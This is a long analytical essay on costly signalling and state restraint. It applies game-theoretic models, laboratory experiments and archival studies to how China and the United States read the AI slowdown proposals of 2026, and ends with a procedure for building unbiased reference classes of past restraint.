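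Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so that cooperation reveals a state's type. A hostile state that imitated a benign one would lose $\alpha$ in the first round, whichever type it faced, but could gain 2 in the second round by exploiting a benign rival. If $t$ is the probability that the rival is benign, the expected gain is $2t$, so a hostile state gains nothing overall by imitating when $\alpha$ is at least $2t$.

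A benign state has to decide whether to take the risk. Cooperating in the first round gains it $\alpha$ immediately and 2 later if the rival is benign, and loses it $\alpha$ if the rival is hostile. When $t$ is below one half, the gesture is therefore both safe enough to make and expensive enough to persuade if

$$2t\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;\frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

With a starting belief of 0.3, the first round has to be worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second for cooperation to distinguish benign states from hostile ones. If less is at stake in the first round, hostile states will sometimes cooperate to set up a later betrayal, and if more is at stake, benign states won't risk cooperating.

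Offensive realism holds that states have to assume the worst about one another, and some scholars in this school think states usually can't find a gesture in this range. Yoder and Haynes call this objection a "Goldilocks problem", in which restraint is either so safe that anyone would show it or so dangerous that nobody will. Kydd answers that a suitable level of stakes always exists, however suspicious the two sides are, and that more suspicious states should start smaller.

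That is right within the model, but the range becomes very narrow, running only from 0.20 to 0.25 with a starting belief of 0.1. A government would have to choose the size of its gesture precisely, based on its rival's private opinion of that government. The model also allows an outcome in which everyone refuses to cooperate in both rounds, which Kydd sets aside as unrealistic. The two states move at the same time, so neither has to hold back first and wait, as Gorbachev did for 19 months.

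### How long a state has to respond

Restraint risky enough to persuade a rival also gives the rival something to exploit. The damage depends partly on how fast the side that showed restraint can recover. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which initially supply 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops alone, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its lead would suggest, but the follower overtakes it if the pause lasts more than 12 months.

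If both countries pause, their visible positions stay the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more computing power and can reach the leader's level sooner. After two years of honest compliance, the time it would need has fallen from 12 months to 5.74 months.

In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both countries pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A country that cheats with a 32 percent chance of being caught in time can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, which is no better than if both had paused. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but they have to work faster as the time the leader has to notice and respond shrinks.

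| Months into the pause | Time a secret follower needs to catch up | Slowest monitoring that deters cheating (average time to find it) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

Faster monitoring costs more. At the prices Gan uses, the countries would pay for inspectors who take 18 months on average to find a secret programme, but would rather race than pay for anything faster. They reach that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement ends. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. Verified safety research by both countries makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

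A delay in restarting also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to resume work, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. The United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did in 1961, and a delay that long would rule out Gan's agreement from the start.

These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs rather than estimating them. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. It counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Finally, it assumes that falling behind during the pause is decisive. In the same simulation, however, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause and is overtaken still reaches the most advanced level first, because it does research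 much faster once it restarts.

A leader will carry out its threat to restart only if it prefers racing to staying paused while the rival advances. Gan bases the model on a scenario in which a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. When Gan puts that risk into the game, the leader prefers to keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. The governments most frightened of an AI race may be the least able to deter cheating by threatening one. The same doubt applies to Lifland's plan for the United States to pause first and resume if China races anyway.

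In Kydd's terms, every country in Gan's model is hostile, because each would rather cheat successfully than cooperate. Their agreement depends on monitoring, so neither country has to judge whether the other is sincere. But if a pause becomes easier to exploit as it goes on, as in Gan's model, staying in it during the second year should do more to persuade a rival of a country's sincerity than joining it did. The rival would have to understand that the danger had grown, though, which it could not learn by comparing the two countries' best AI models.

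### Laboratory tests

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. The computer paired players at random, assigned each a benign or hostile type and showed them the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). The first-round stakes ranged from one fifth to twice the size of the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type for a 50-cent prize and reported how confident they were. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

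The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Players' trust also rose more after cooperation in a high-stakes first round. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

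But they cooperated far less than the model predicted. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that all benign pairs would cooperate in the second round. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent, and it reached only 54 percent when each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign.

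Some players were too suspicious for their own good. In situations where a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43 percent did not. With high trust and moderate stakes, cooperating in the first round was worth an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 for refusing. The players who refused also judged their partners less well. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for the players who cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the others.

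Initial trust mattered more than Kydd's conclusions suggest. When each player had a one-third chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. This result counts against the claim that benign states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first, though it is consistent with the mathematics, because the range of workable stakes shrinks as trust falls.

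An experiment on students playing for a dollar can't show how often governments would make the same mistakes. Officials have more experience and more at stake, and may behave more rationally, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. The students also had a much easier task than judging a real rival, because they knew the exact odds of facing a hostile partner, what each type of partner wanted and whether their partner had cooperated. An American official in 1961 did not know whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing, and could only guess what it wanted.

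The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's idea of announced, gradual concessions. In one experiment, reported in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Each faced one of four preprogrammed strategies. The one based on Osgood's idea began with a general statement of intent, announced each choice, and retaliated to some extent if the other player took advantage. Another also made announcements but used them to deceive, and a third copied the opponent's last move without communicating.

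Lindskold's experiments generally favoured Osgood's approach. Players cooperated more with an opponent who announced conciliatory moves and then made them. This result conflicts with the simplest view of signalling, in which announcements have no effect because an insincere player can make them as easily as a sincere one. Players in the laboratory, however, could compare each announcement with the move that followed, so an opponent who kept its word for ten rounds built up a record. An observer of a secret weapons programme may have to wait 18 years to compare words with actions, as the Americans did with Biopreparat.

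The experiment with Collins compared whole strategies, so it can't separate the effects of the opening statement, the honest announcements and the retaliation. The programmed opponent also had no intentions to discover, no generals or voters to satisfy and no history with the other player. Using groups as well as individuals made the test a little more like diplomacy, because governments decide in groups.

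### How the public reads a costly signal

In Kydd's model, the cost of a signal is a fact that both sides can see. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested whether the recipient's outlook also matters. It reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

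Costly signals drove opinions further apart, because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general beliefs and find fault with information that doesn't. Hawks start with more reason for doubt, so on this account a concession meant to win them over may mainly persuade doves.

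People's beliefs can diverge without any bias, however. In the first table above, restraint with a $q$ of 0.1 raises one observer's belief from 0.1 to 0.47 and another's from 0.3 to 0.77. Both interpret the evidence in the same way, yet the more trusting observer moves further, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30. A smaller shift therefore doesn't prove motivated scepticism. Stronger evidence would be that hawks and doves disagree about $q$, with the hawks insisting that a dishonest Iran would have made the same concessions.

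In either case, the sender has to know whom it is trying to persuade. If the officials who judge a halt already distrust the sender, they may respond much less than the average participant in an experiment.

The Iran deal was a negotiated agreement with inspections, so the results may not carry over to unilateral restraint. The deal had also divided the American parties, and some respondents may have been expressing party loyalty as well as a judgement about Iran. Above all, members of the public don't read intelligence reports and aren't held responsible for being wrong. Their opinions can limit what leaders do, but those opinions are indirect evidence of what leaders think.

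### Leaders and intelligence agencies

Evidence about real decision-makers has to come from archives. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents to find out which facts leaders and intelligence agencies relied on when they judged an adversary's long-term intentions. The study covers how the United States viewed the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

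Yarhi-Milo's study compares three explanations. The first is that observers pay attention to actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining an organisation that limits a state's freedom. The second is that they look at military strength, especially large changes in weapons programmes. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own, is that what observers notice depends on their expectations and jobs. The documents strongly supported the third explanation and gave mixed support to the other two.

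On this account, leaders may ignore an action that required real sacrifice and give great weight to something vivid that required none, particularly their impression of a foreign leader they have met. They often do so against the advice of their own experts, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo. Intelligence agencies spend much of their effort counting an adversary's weapons and tend to infer its intentions from the count.

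People in the same government can therefore read a single act of restraint differently. Analysts who count weapons should notice when a state destroys a stockpile. They have less to notice when it promises not to develop its next weapon, because its existing weapons remain. A president may care little about either and remember a telephone call. Bush's call to Gorbachev in 1991 fits this pattern, but personal contact has limits. Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985 and concluded the next month that the United States would have to keep testing.

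Leaders' expectations also affect how they interpret a costly step. Yarhi-Milo expects a hawkish leader to dismiss it as a trick or attribute it to the adversary's economic problems. She contrasts this with Bayesian updating, in which contrary evidence should always weaken a belief at least a little. But an observer who follows Bayes' rule will also keep the same belief if they think an insincere sender is just as likely as a sincere one to show restraint, as the first table shows for a $q$ of 0.8. Any bias would lie in how the observer arrived at that estimate.

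Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves aside whether the observers were right about their adversaries, so the study can't show that leaders would judge better by following costly signals. The three cases also come from periods when relations were changing dramatically, and leaders may pay attention to different things in calmer times. All the observers were American or British, so using the study to predict how Beijing would read American restraint requires assuming that Chinese leaders and agencies form their judgements in a similar way.

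### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

Ole Holsti's *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), which Yarhi-Milo lists among the important works on such biases, is a study of one very suspicious observer, Eisenhower's secretary of state John Foster Dulles. Holsti analysed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union and compared Dulles's overall opinion of the country with his view of its hostility, its strength and the success of its foreign policy.

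Dulles's opinion of the Soviet Union hardly improved when he saw it as less hostile. He tended to see it as weaker or less successful at those times, and explained its milder behaviour that way. When the Soviet government announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that the men might work on nuclear weapons instead.

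The simple Bayesian example leaves out this possibility because it has only two kinds of sender. Suppose Dulles had put the chance of a sincere Soviet Union at 10 percent, an insincere and weak one at 30 percent, and an insincere and strong one at 60 percent. Suppose also that the first two kinds had an 80 percent chance of cutting their armies, and the third a 10 percent chance. After seeing the cuts, he should raise his belief in a sincere rival from 10 to 21 percent, and in an insincere and weak one from 30 to 63 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how real restraint can mostly convince an observer that the sender is in trouble, in which case the observer might well keep up the pressure.

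The Soviet Union did have economic reasons for the cuts and was coming to rely more on nuclear weapons, so Dulles may have been partly right. Holsti's method measures how consistent Dulles's beliefs were, not whether they were wrong. Dulles's reasoning would be flawed if he took hostility as proof of bad faith and conciliation as proof of weakness, because then nothing a sincere Soviet leader did could have changed his mind.

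Dulles's public statements are also an imperfect guide to what he believed, because he was addressing Congress, allies and the Soviet government as well. In private he could imagine how the Soviets saw his own government. When American scientists revised their estimates of underground tests in 1959, Dulles foresaw that Moscow would see the revision as a breach of faith.

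## How Beijing and Washington read the AI slowdown proposals of 2026

In 1956 John Foster Dulles attributed the Soviet troop cuts to economic need. In September 2026 a Chinese technology analyst said the American company Anthropic had called for slower AI development partly because of the timing of a share sale. The two judgements are similar, but the Soviet Union had announced a definite cut in its own forces, whereas Anthropic had not yet slowed anything. The Chinese reaction is direct evidence of how a rival judges talk of AI restraint, but it is mostly a reaction to proposals.

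### What the companies offered

The September proposal followed months of similar calls. In June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Fudan University, the report recommended that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections, including that the industry could in theory stop the work itself.

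Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but admitting them does not slow AI development. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

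Amodei also wanted the United States to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

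To an American reader, the two halves fit together, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before anyone overtakes it. A Chinese reader could see them as a request to accept a bigger handicap now and discuss a common pace later. In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic wrote that successful engagement with China on safety was most likely if America had defended its advantage in computing power. The Baruch Plan had a similar order, in which the Americans would have given up their bombs only at the end.

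Anthropic began to hold back some of its work on 30 November, but news reports disagreed about what it had stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a pause but proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company was also delaying training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead reported a pause in the general release of new models, which would be a different kind of restraint.

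On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who would hold back | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Nobody, though it helps others to check | Under way at Anthropic |
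| 12 September | Agreed limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democracies, and China if possible | Proposal |
| 12 September | Tighter controls on chips | China, through American policy | Proposal |
| 30 November | Wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research | All frontier companies, by law | Proposal |
| 30 November | The same with a 14-day wait | Anthropic | Commitment, as an experiment |
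| 30 November | Delay of at least six weeks to a training run | Anthropic | Under way |
| 30 November | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Laboratories that agree | Proposal |

The restraint was small and therefore a weak signal. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that the delayed training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

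The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, and announced the delay 11 days later. This could mean that the announcement was not meant to impress share buyers, or that Anthropic held it back until it had their money.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

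In its June report, Anthropic preferred a coordinated halt to a pause by one laboratory. In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

An observer who remembers February has a reason to discount that last promise. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise of future restraint rather than ended restraint already in progress, so this was not a reversal in the usual sense. It may still make others doubt the company, as Khrushchev's return to nuclear testing made others doubt Gorbachev. However, Anthropic changed its policy in public, and a company planning to cheat would have done better to keep the commitment on paper.

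Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it is not always obvious when circumstances left it no choice.

### The answer from Beijing

China's foreign ministry responded within two days, but it is unclear what it was responding to. When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Two reports in the state newspaper Global Times described his answer differently. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow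 down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, presented it as a response to the talk of slowing down, while *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) presented it as a response to Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten the United States. A government could easily reject that argument without having decided its position on a slowdown.

The commerce ministry's reaction is even less certain. Stan reports that it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) links the ministry's remarks to a separate dispute over American charges that Chinese companies had trained their models on the output of American ones. If that is right, the remarks that seem to be the harshest official criticism of the slowdown were about that dispute.

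The researchers the state newspaper interviewed were more specific. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, saw a contradiction in asking for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the call suited a company about to sell shares, because the company could present slower growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University expected audits and safety tests to burden small companies more than the leading companies that had asked for them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company would actually slow down.

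Ma's prediction can be tested against events, and Global Times tried to do so. The newspaper argued that a company which believed in slowing down would act accordingly, and listed Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. These contracts are hard to interpret, because a company that trained new models more slowly would still need computers to serve its customers and study its existing models. The newspaper also cited OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, but that came in early September, before OpenAI had endorsed a slowdown.

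Many Americans made the same accusations. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to get rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the company that was winning the race help set its speed. The Chinese researchers may therefore have been drawing ordinary conclusions from Amodei's text and Anthropic's interests. The newspaper may also have picked researchers and American critics who agreed with its line.

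### What people in China may believe

Chinese ministries' statements and researchers' comments to state newspapers are not good evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. Ministries announce the position their government wants others to hear, and researchers may choose their words knowing that the state owns the newspaper. The KGB's briefings to Soviet weapons scientists were similarly poor evidence of what the KGB thought.

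A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes closer. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu Shengyu expected AI to match his own work within six months to a year, and saw no point in holding back, because other companies' models would end his career anyway. He also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the best of it. He wrote with the censors in mind, so even this post is not wholly unguarded. He was also worried about what Anthropic would do with its power, and someone could share that worry while believing that Amodei sincerely means to slow down.

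People can also doubt an American company and still worry about AI. Castillo and Chan report that China's minister of state security has called for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", though a security minister may mainly mean risks from spies and to domestic order. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, accused American AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their value, but warned in the same interview that people should take the long-term risks seriously. At the Washington summit in late September, President Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

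At the summit, the two countries also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* notes that both governments confirmed the channel. This should not count as reciprocation, because neither country gave anything up and they had planned the summit before Amodei's essay appeared. But a later sender could use the channel to explain a halt privately before announcing it, as Bidgood and Revill recommend.

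### Washington presses ahead

American leaders rejected the slowdown as quickly as Beijing did. On 13 September Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted laboratories to be held responsible for what they made, but thought it important to stay ahead.

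At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later welcomed the accord for encouraging steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Washington had adopted his plan's checks on companies but not its measures to slow them down.

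Johnson and Bessent relied on the usual objection to restraint, that rivals would use the time. Amodei takes this objection seriously too. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

The politicians' statements probably affected how Chinese observers interpreted the executives' statements. The researchers Qi interviewed thought that the companies were asking for a slowdown and the officials were refusing one for the same reason, to keep China behind. That seems too simple, since the companies and the officials wanted different laws. But even an observer who trusted Amodei completely could conclude that the United States would not slow down soon, because its president talks of winning.

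### A company cannot bind its government

The Cold War offers came from governments that controlled the weapons they offered to give up. Amodei controls one company. He can delay a training run, but he can't make OpenAI wait, relax an export control in return for a Chinese concession, or promise that the next president will do so. Stan remarks that the commerce ministry treated an executive's blog post as White House policy. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complains of the same confusion from the American side and notes that Amodei had told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China".

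Anthropic's dealings with Washington make it even harder to tell whom the company speaks for. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the press reported in June that Anthropic was placing engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The NSA work makes Anthropic look like part of the American state, while the order shows that the state can overrule it. Neither gives Beijing a reason to treat Anthropic's restraint as a sign of future American policy.

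A company's restraint may mean more to other companies. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" within hours of the September essay, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. After OpenAI proposed its capability limits, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores on the suggested measure and offered to work together, though he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure was easy to game. These are still only offers, but if the companies hold back together, Asilomar will be a closer precedent than Gorbachev's test moratorium.

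Lifland's argument that an American pause would "signal seriousness to China" is about a different sender and a much larger step. Such a pause would surprise the Chinese researchers who said in September that no slowdown would happen, and a surprising act should change more minds than an expected one. It would also be expensive, unlike anything Anthropic has done so far.

The weak point of Lifland's proposal is his fallback. If China races despite the pause, he would have the United States resume development and look for ways to slow China down. Knowing this might give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but it might equally make the pause look like the first step in the containment that Chinese researchers already see in Amodei's chip controls. Beijing would also gain from drawing out the talks, since in Gan's model a follower catches up during a one-sided halt.

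How much Beijing's view of American motives matters depends on how long AI needs to slow down. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and the November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly. If he is right, the United States could do much of what is needed whatever Beijing thinks of its motives. Lifland thinks the slowdown will need to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so very low risk probably requires an international deal. The whole plan would then depend on Beijing believing the United States.

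Nobody has tried the American pause that Lifland proposes, and the Chinese ministries and researchers gave their verdicts at least ten weeks before Anthropic delayed its training run. By 5 December the delay was five days old. Whatever Chinese companies happened to do around the same time is a poor substitute for evidence of how China would respond to an actual pause or delay. DeepSeek, for instance, had released a new model by the day after Amodei's September essay. Listing that release as a precedent for a rival ignoring a call for restraint would be misleading, because DeepSeek must have been preparing it before the essay was published.

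## How to build a fairer reference class

The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) rests on the core premise that arms control has worked and will continue to work, though it acknowledges that this may be wrong. Many arguments about AI start from a similar belief about how often restraint works. People form these beliefs mostly from the cases they hear about, and simple arithmetic shows how misleading those cases can be.

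Suppose that restraint succeeds in a proportion $p$ of all cases, and that writers cite any given success with probability $a$ and any given failure with probability $b$. The share of successes among the cited cases is then

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

Suppose the true success rate is 30 percent. If writers cite 60 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, 72 percent of the cases a reader sees will be successes. If they instead cite 20 percent of the successes and 50 percent of the failures, only about 15 percent will be. Two people who each read one of these literatures would disagree sharply about the same history, even though everything they read was true.

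Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters. The true odds of success here are 3 to 7, and if each success is six times as likely to be cited as each failure, the odds in the literature are 18 to 7, or 72 percent successes. Reading more of the same literature reduces random error but not the bias. A reader who knew the ratio could work backwards to the true rate. But if successes might be anywhere from one to six times as likely to be cited, a literature with 72 percent successes is compatible with any true rate from 30 to 72 percent. Nobody has measured the ratio for writing on AI, and measuring it would require a full list of cases to compare with the cited ones.

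### Choosing cases by how they ended

The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that this kind of selection distorts explanations as well as rates. Scholars of economic development had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) scored labour repression from 1 to 4 across the developing world and compared it with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often.

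A researcher can also select on the outcome without looking at it. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for more than half of the variation in growth, compared with 7 percent in the wider sample. East Asia grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year and Latin America by 2.2 percent, so choosing countries by region also selected them for growth. Choosing cases of restraint by period carries the same risk. A sample of every superpower initiative from 1987 to 1992 would cover the end of the Cold War, when many kinds of friendly gesture had an unusually good chance of success.

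Geddes also retested Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help set off revolutions in societies with a certain structure. Skocpol had worked mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with roughly the right structure and checked whether a revolution came within twenty years of a serious military defeat. A revolution followed only one of the eight defeats, in Bolivia, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a defeat. The test worked because it started from the supposed cause and then looked at what followed. A fair study of restraint would likewise start from decisions to hold back, and would include treaties only where such a decision led to one.

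Geddes doesn't dismiss studies that begin with a known outcome, which are good at showing how something happened and suggesting causes. The history of the 1991 arms cuts is useful in this way, but it can't show how often such cuts draw a response.

### Senders choose their moments

Even a complete list of halts could give the wrong rate of response from rivals, because governments choose when to hold back, and presumably prefer to do so when they give up little by it or are likely to be believed. Suppose a government has 100 opportunities for restraint. On 40 of them relations are good, and the rival would respond 60 percent of the time. On the other 60 relations are bad, and the rival would respond 10 percent of the time. If governments held back on all 100 occasions, rivals would respond on 30. But if they hold back on only 20 of the good occasions and 6 of the bad ones, a historian who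 finds every case will count about 13 responses in 26 cases, or about half.

That historian's rate is correct for governments that choose their moments well. But a government on poor terms with its rival has a 10 percent chance, so the rate is badly wrong for it. Researchers can correct this by recording how hostile relations were before each halt and comparing cases with similar hostility. Finding more cases is not a substitute for this comparison.

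*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) shows that self-selection can even reverse an apparent relationship. The paper studies crises in which one state threatens another and a third steps in to protect the target. A state that expects the protector to fight will usually leave the target alone. If it threatens the target anyway, it probably wants something very badly, so a further warning is unlikely to stop it. Warnings can therefore fail most often in the crises where they are most believable. Something similar could happen with restraint. A government that makes a large concession to a very hostile rival may be in unusual trouble at home, and the rival may respond to that trouble rather than to the concession.

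A different bias arises when states choose restraint because it is easy. They tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance doesn't show that they would comply with a demanding treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She goes to thirty concerts, counts the mistakes and finds no difference between her district and one that has kept its rehearsals. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) likewise distinguishes between two possibilities, that a treaty changes what states do or that it merely attracts those that were already going to comply.

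In one of Downs and colleagues' examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country would punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The numbers come from assumed payoffs, but the reasoning applies to AI. Compliance with a two-week delay would be weak evidence that a halt of several years would hold.

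A list of precedents can also be biased when nobody leaves anything out on purpose. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, point out that studies of all existing countries can mislead if the thing under study helped determine which countries survived. Lists of halts could have the same problem. A halt that ends after two weeks may never appear in a history book, and a halt that rivals match probably lasts longer than one they ignore. A list that seems complete could therefore contain too many successes.

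### A procedure

Building a fairer reference class should begin with defining the question and the unit of analysis. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a review of selection bias in qualitative research, notes that arguments about such bias sometimes stall over which outcome a study is meant to explain. For AI, the question is usually whether a sender can hold back, whether a rival will do the same, or whether the rival will believe the sender. A suitable unit for the last two is one sender's decision to hold back one technology while a named rival watches.

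The next step is to set the *sampling frame*, the list or rule that fixes which cases are eligible before anyone looks at their outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) provide a good model in *Dual Use Deception*, though they study agreements. They set out to list every type of weapon or weapon platform that states had used since about 1760. They defined what counted, excluded components and means of production, and went through several existing lists of technologies, ending with 24 types. They also read the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to confirm that their list included every technology a treaty had limited.

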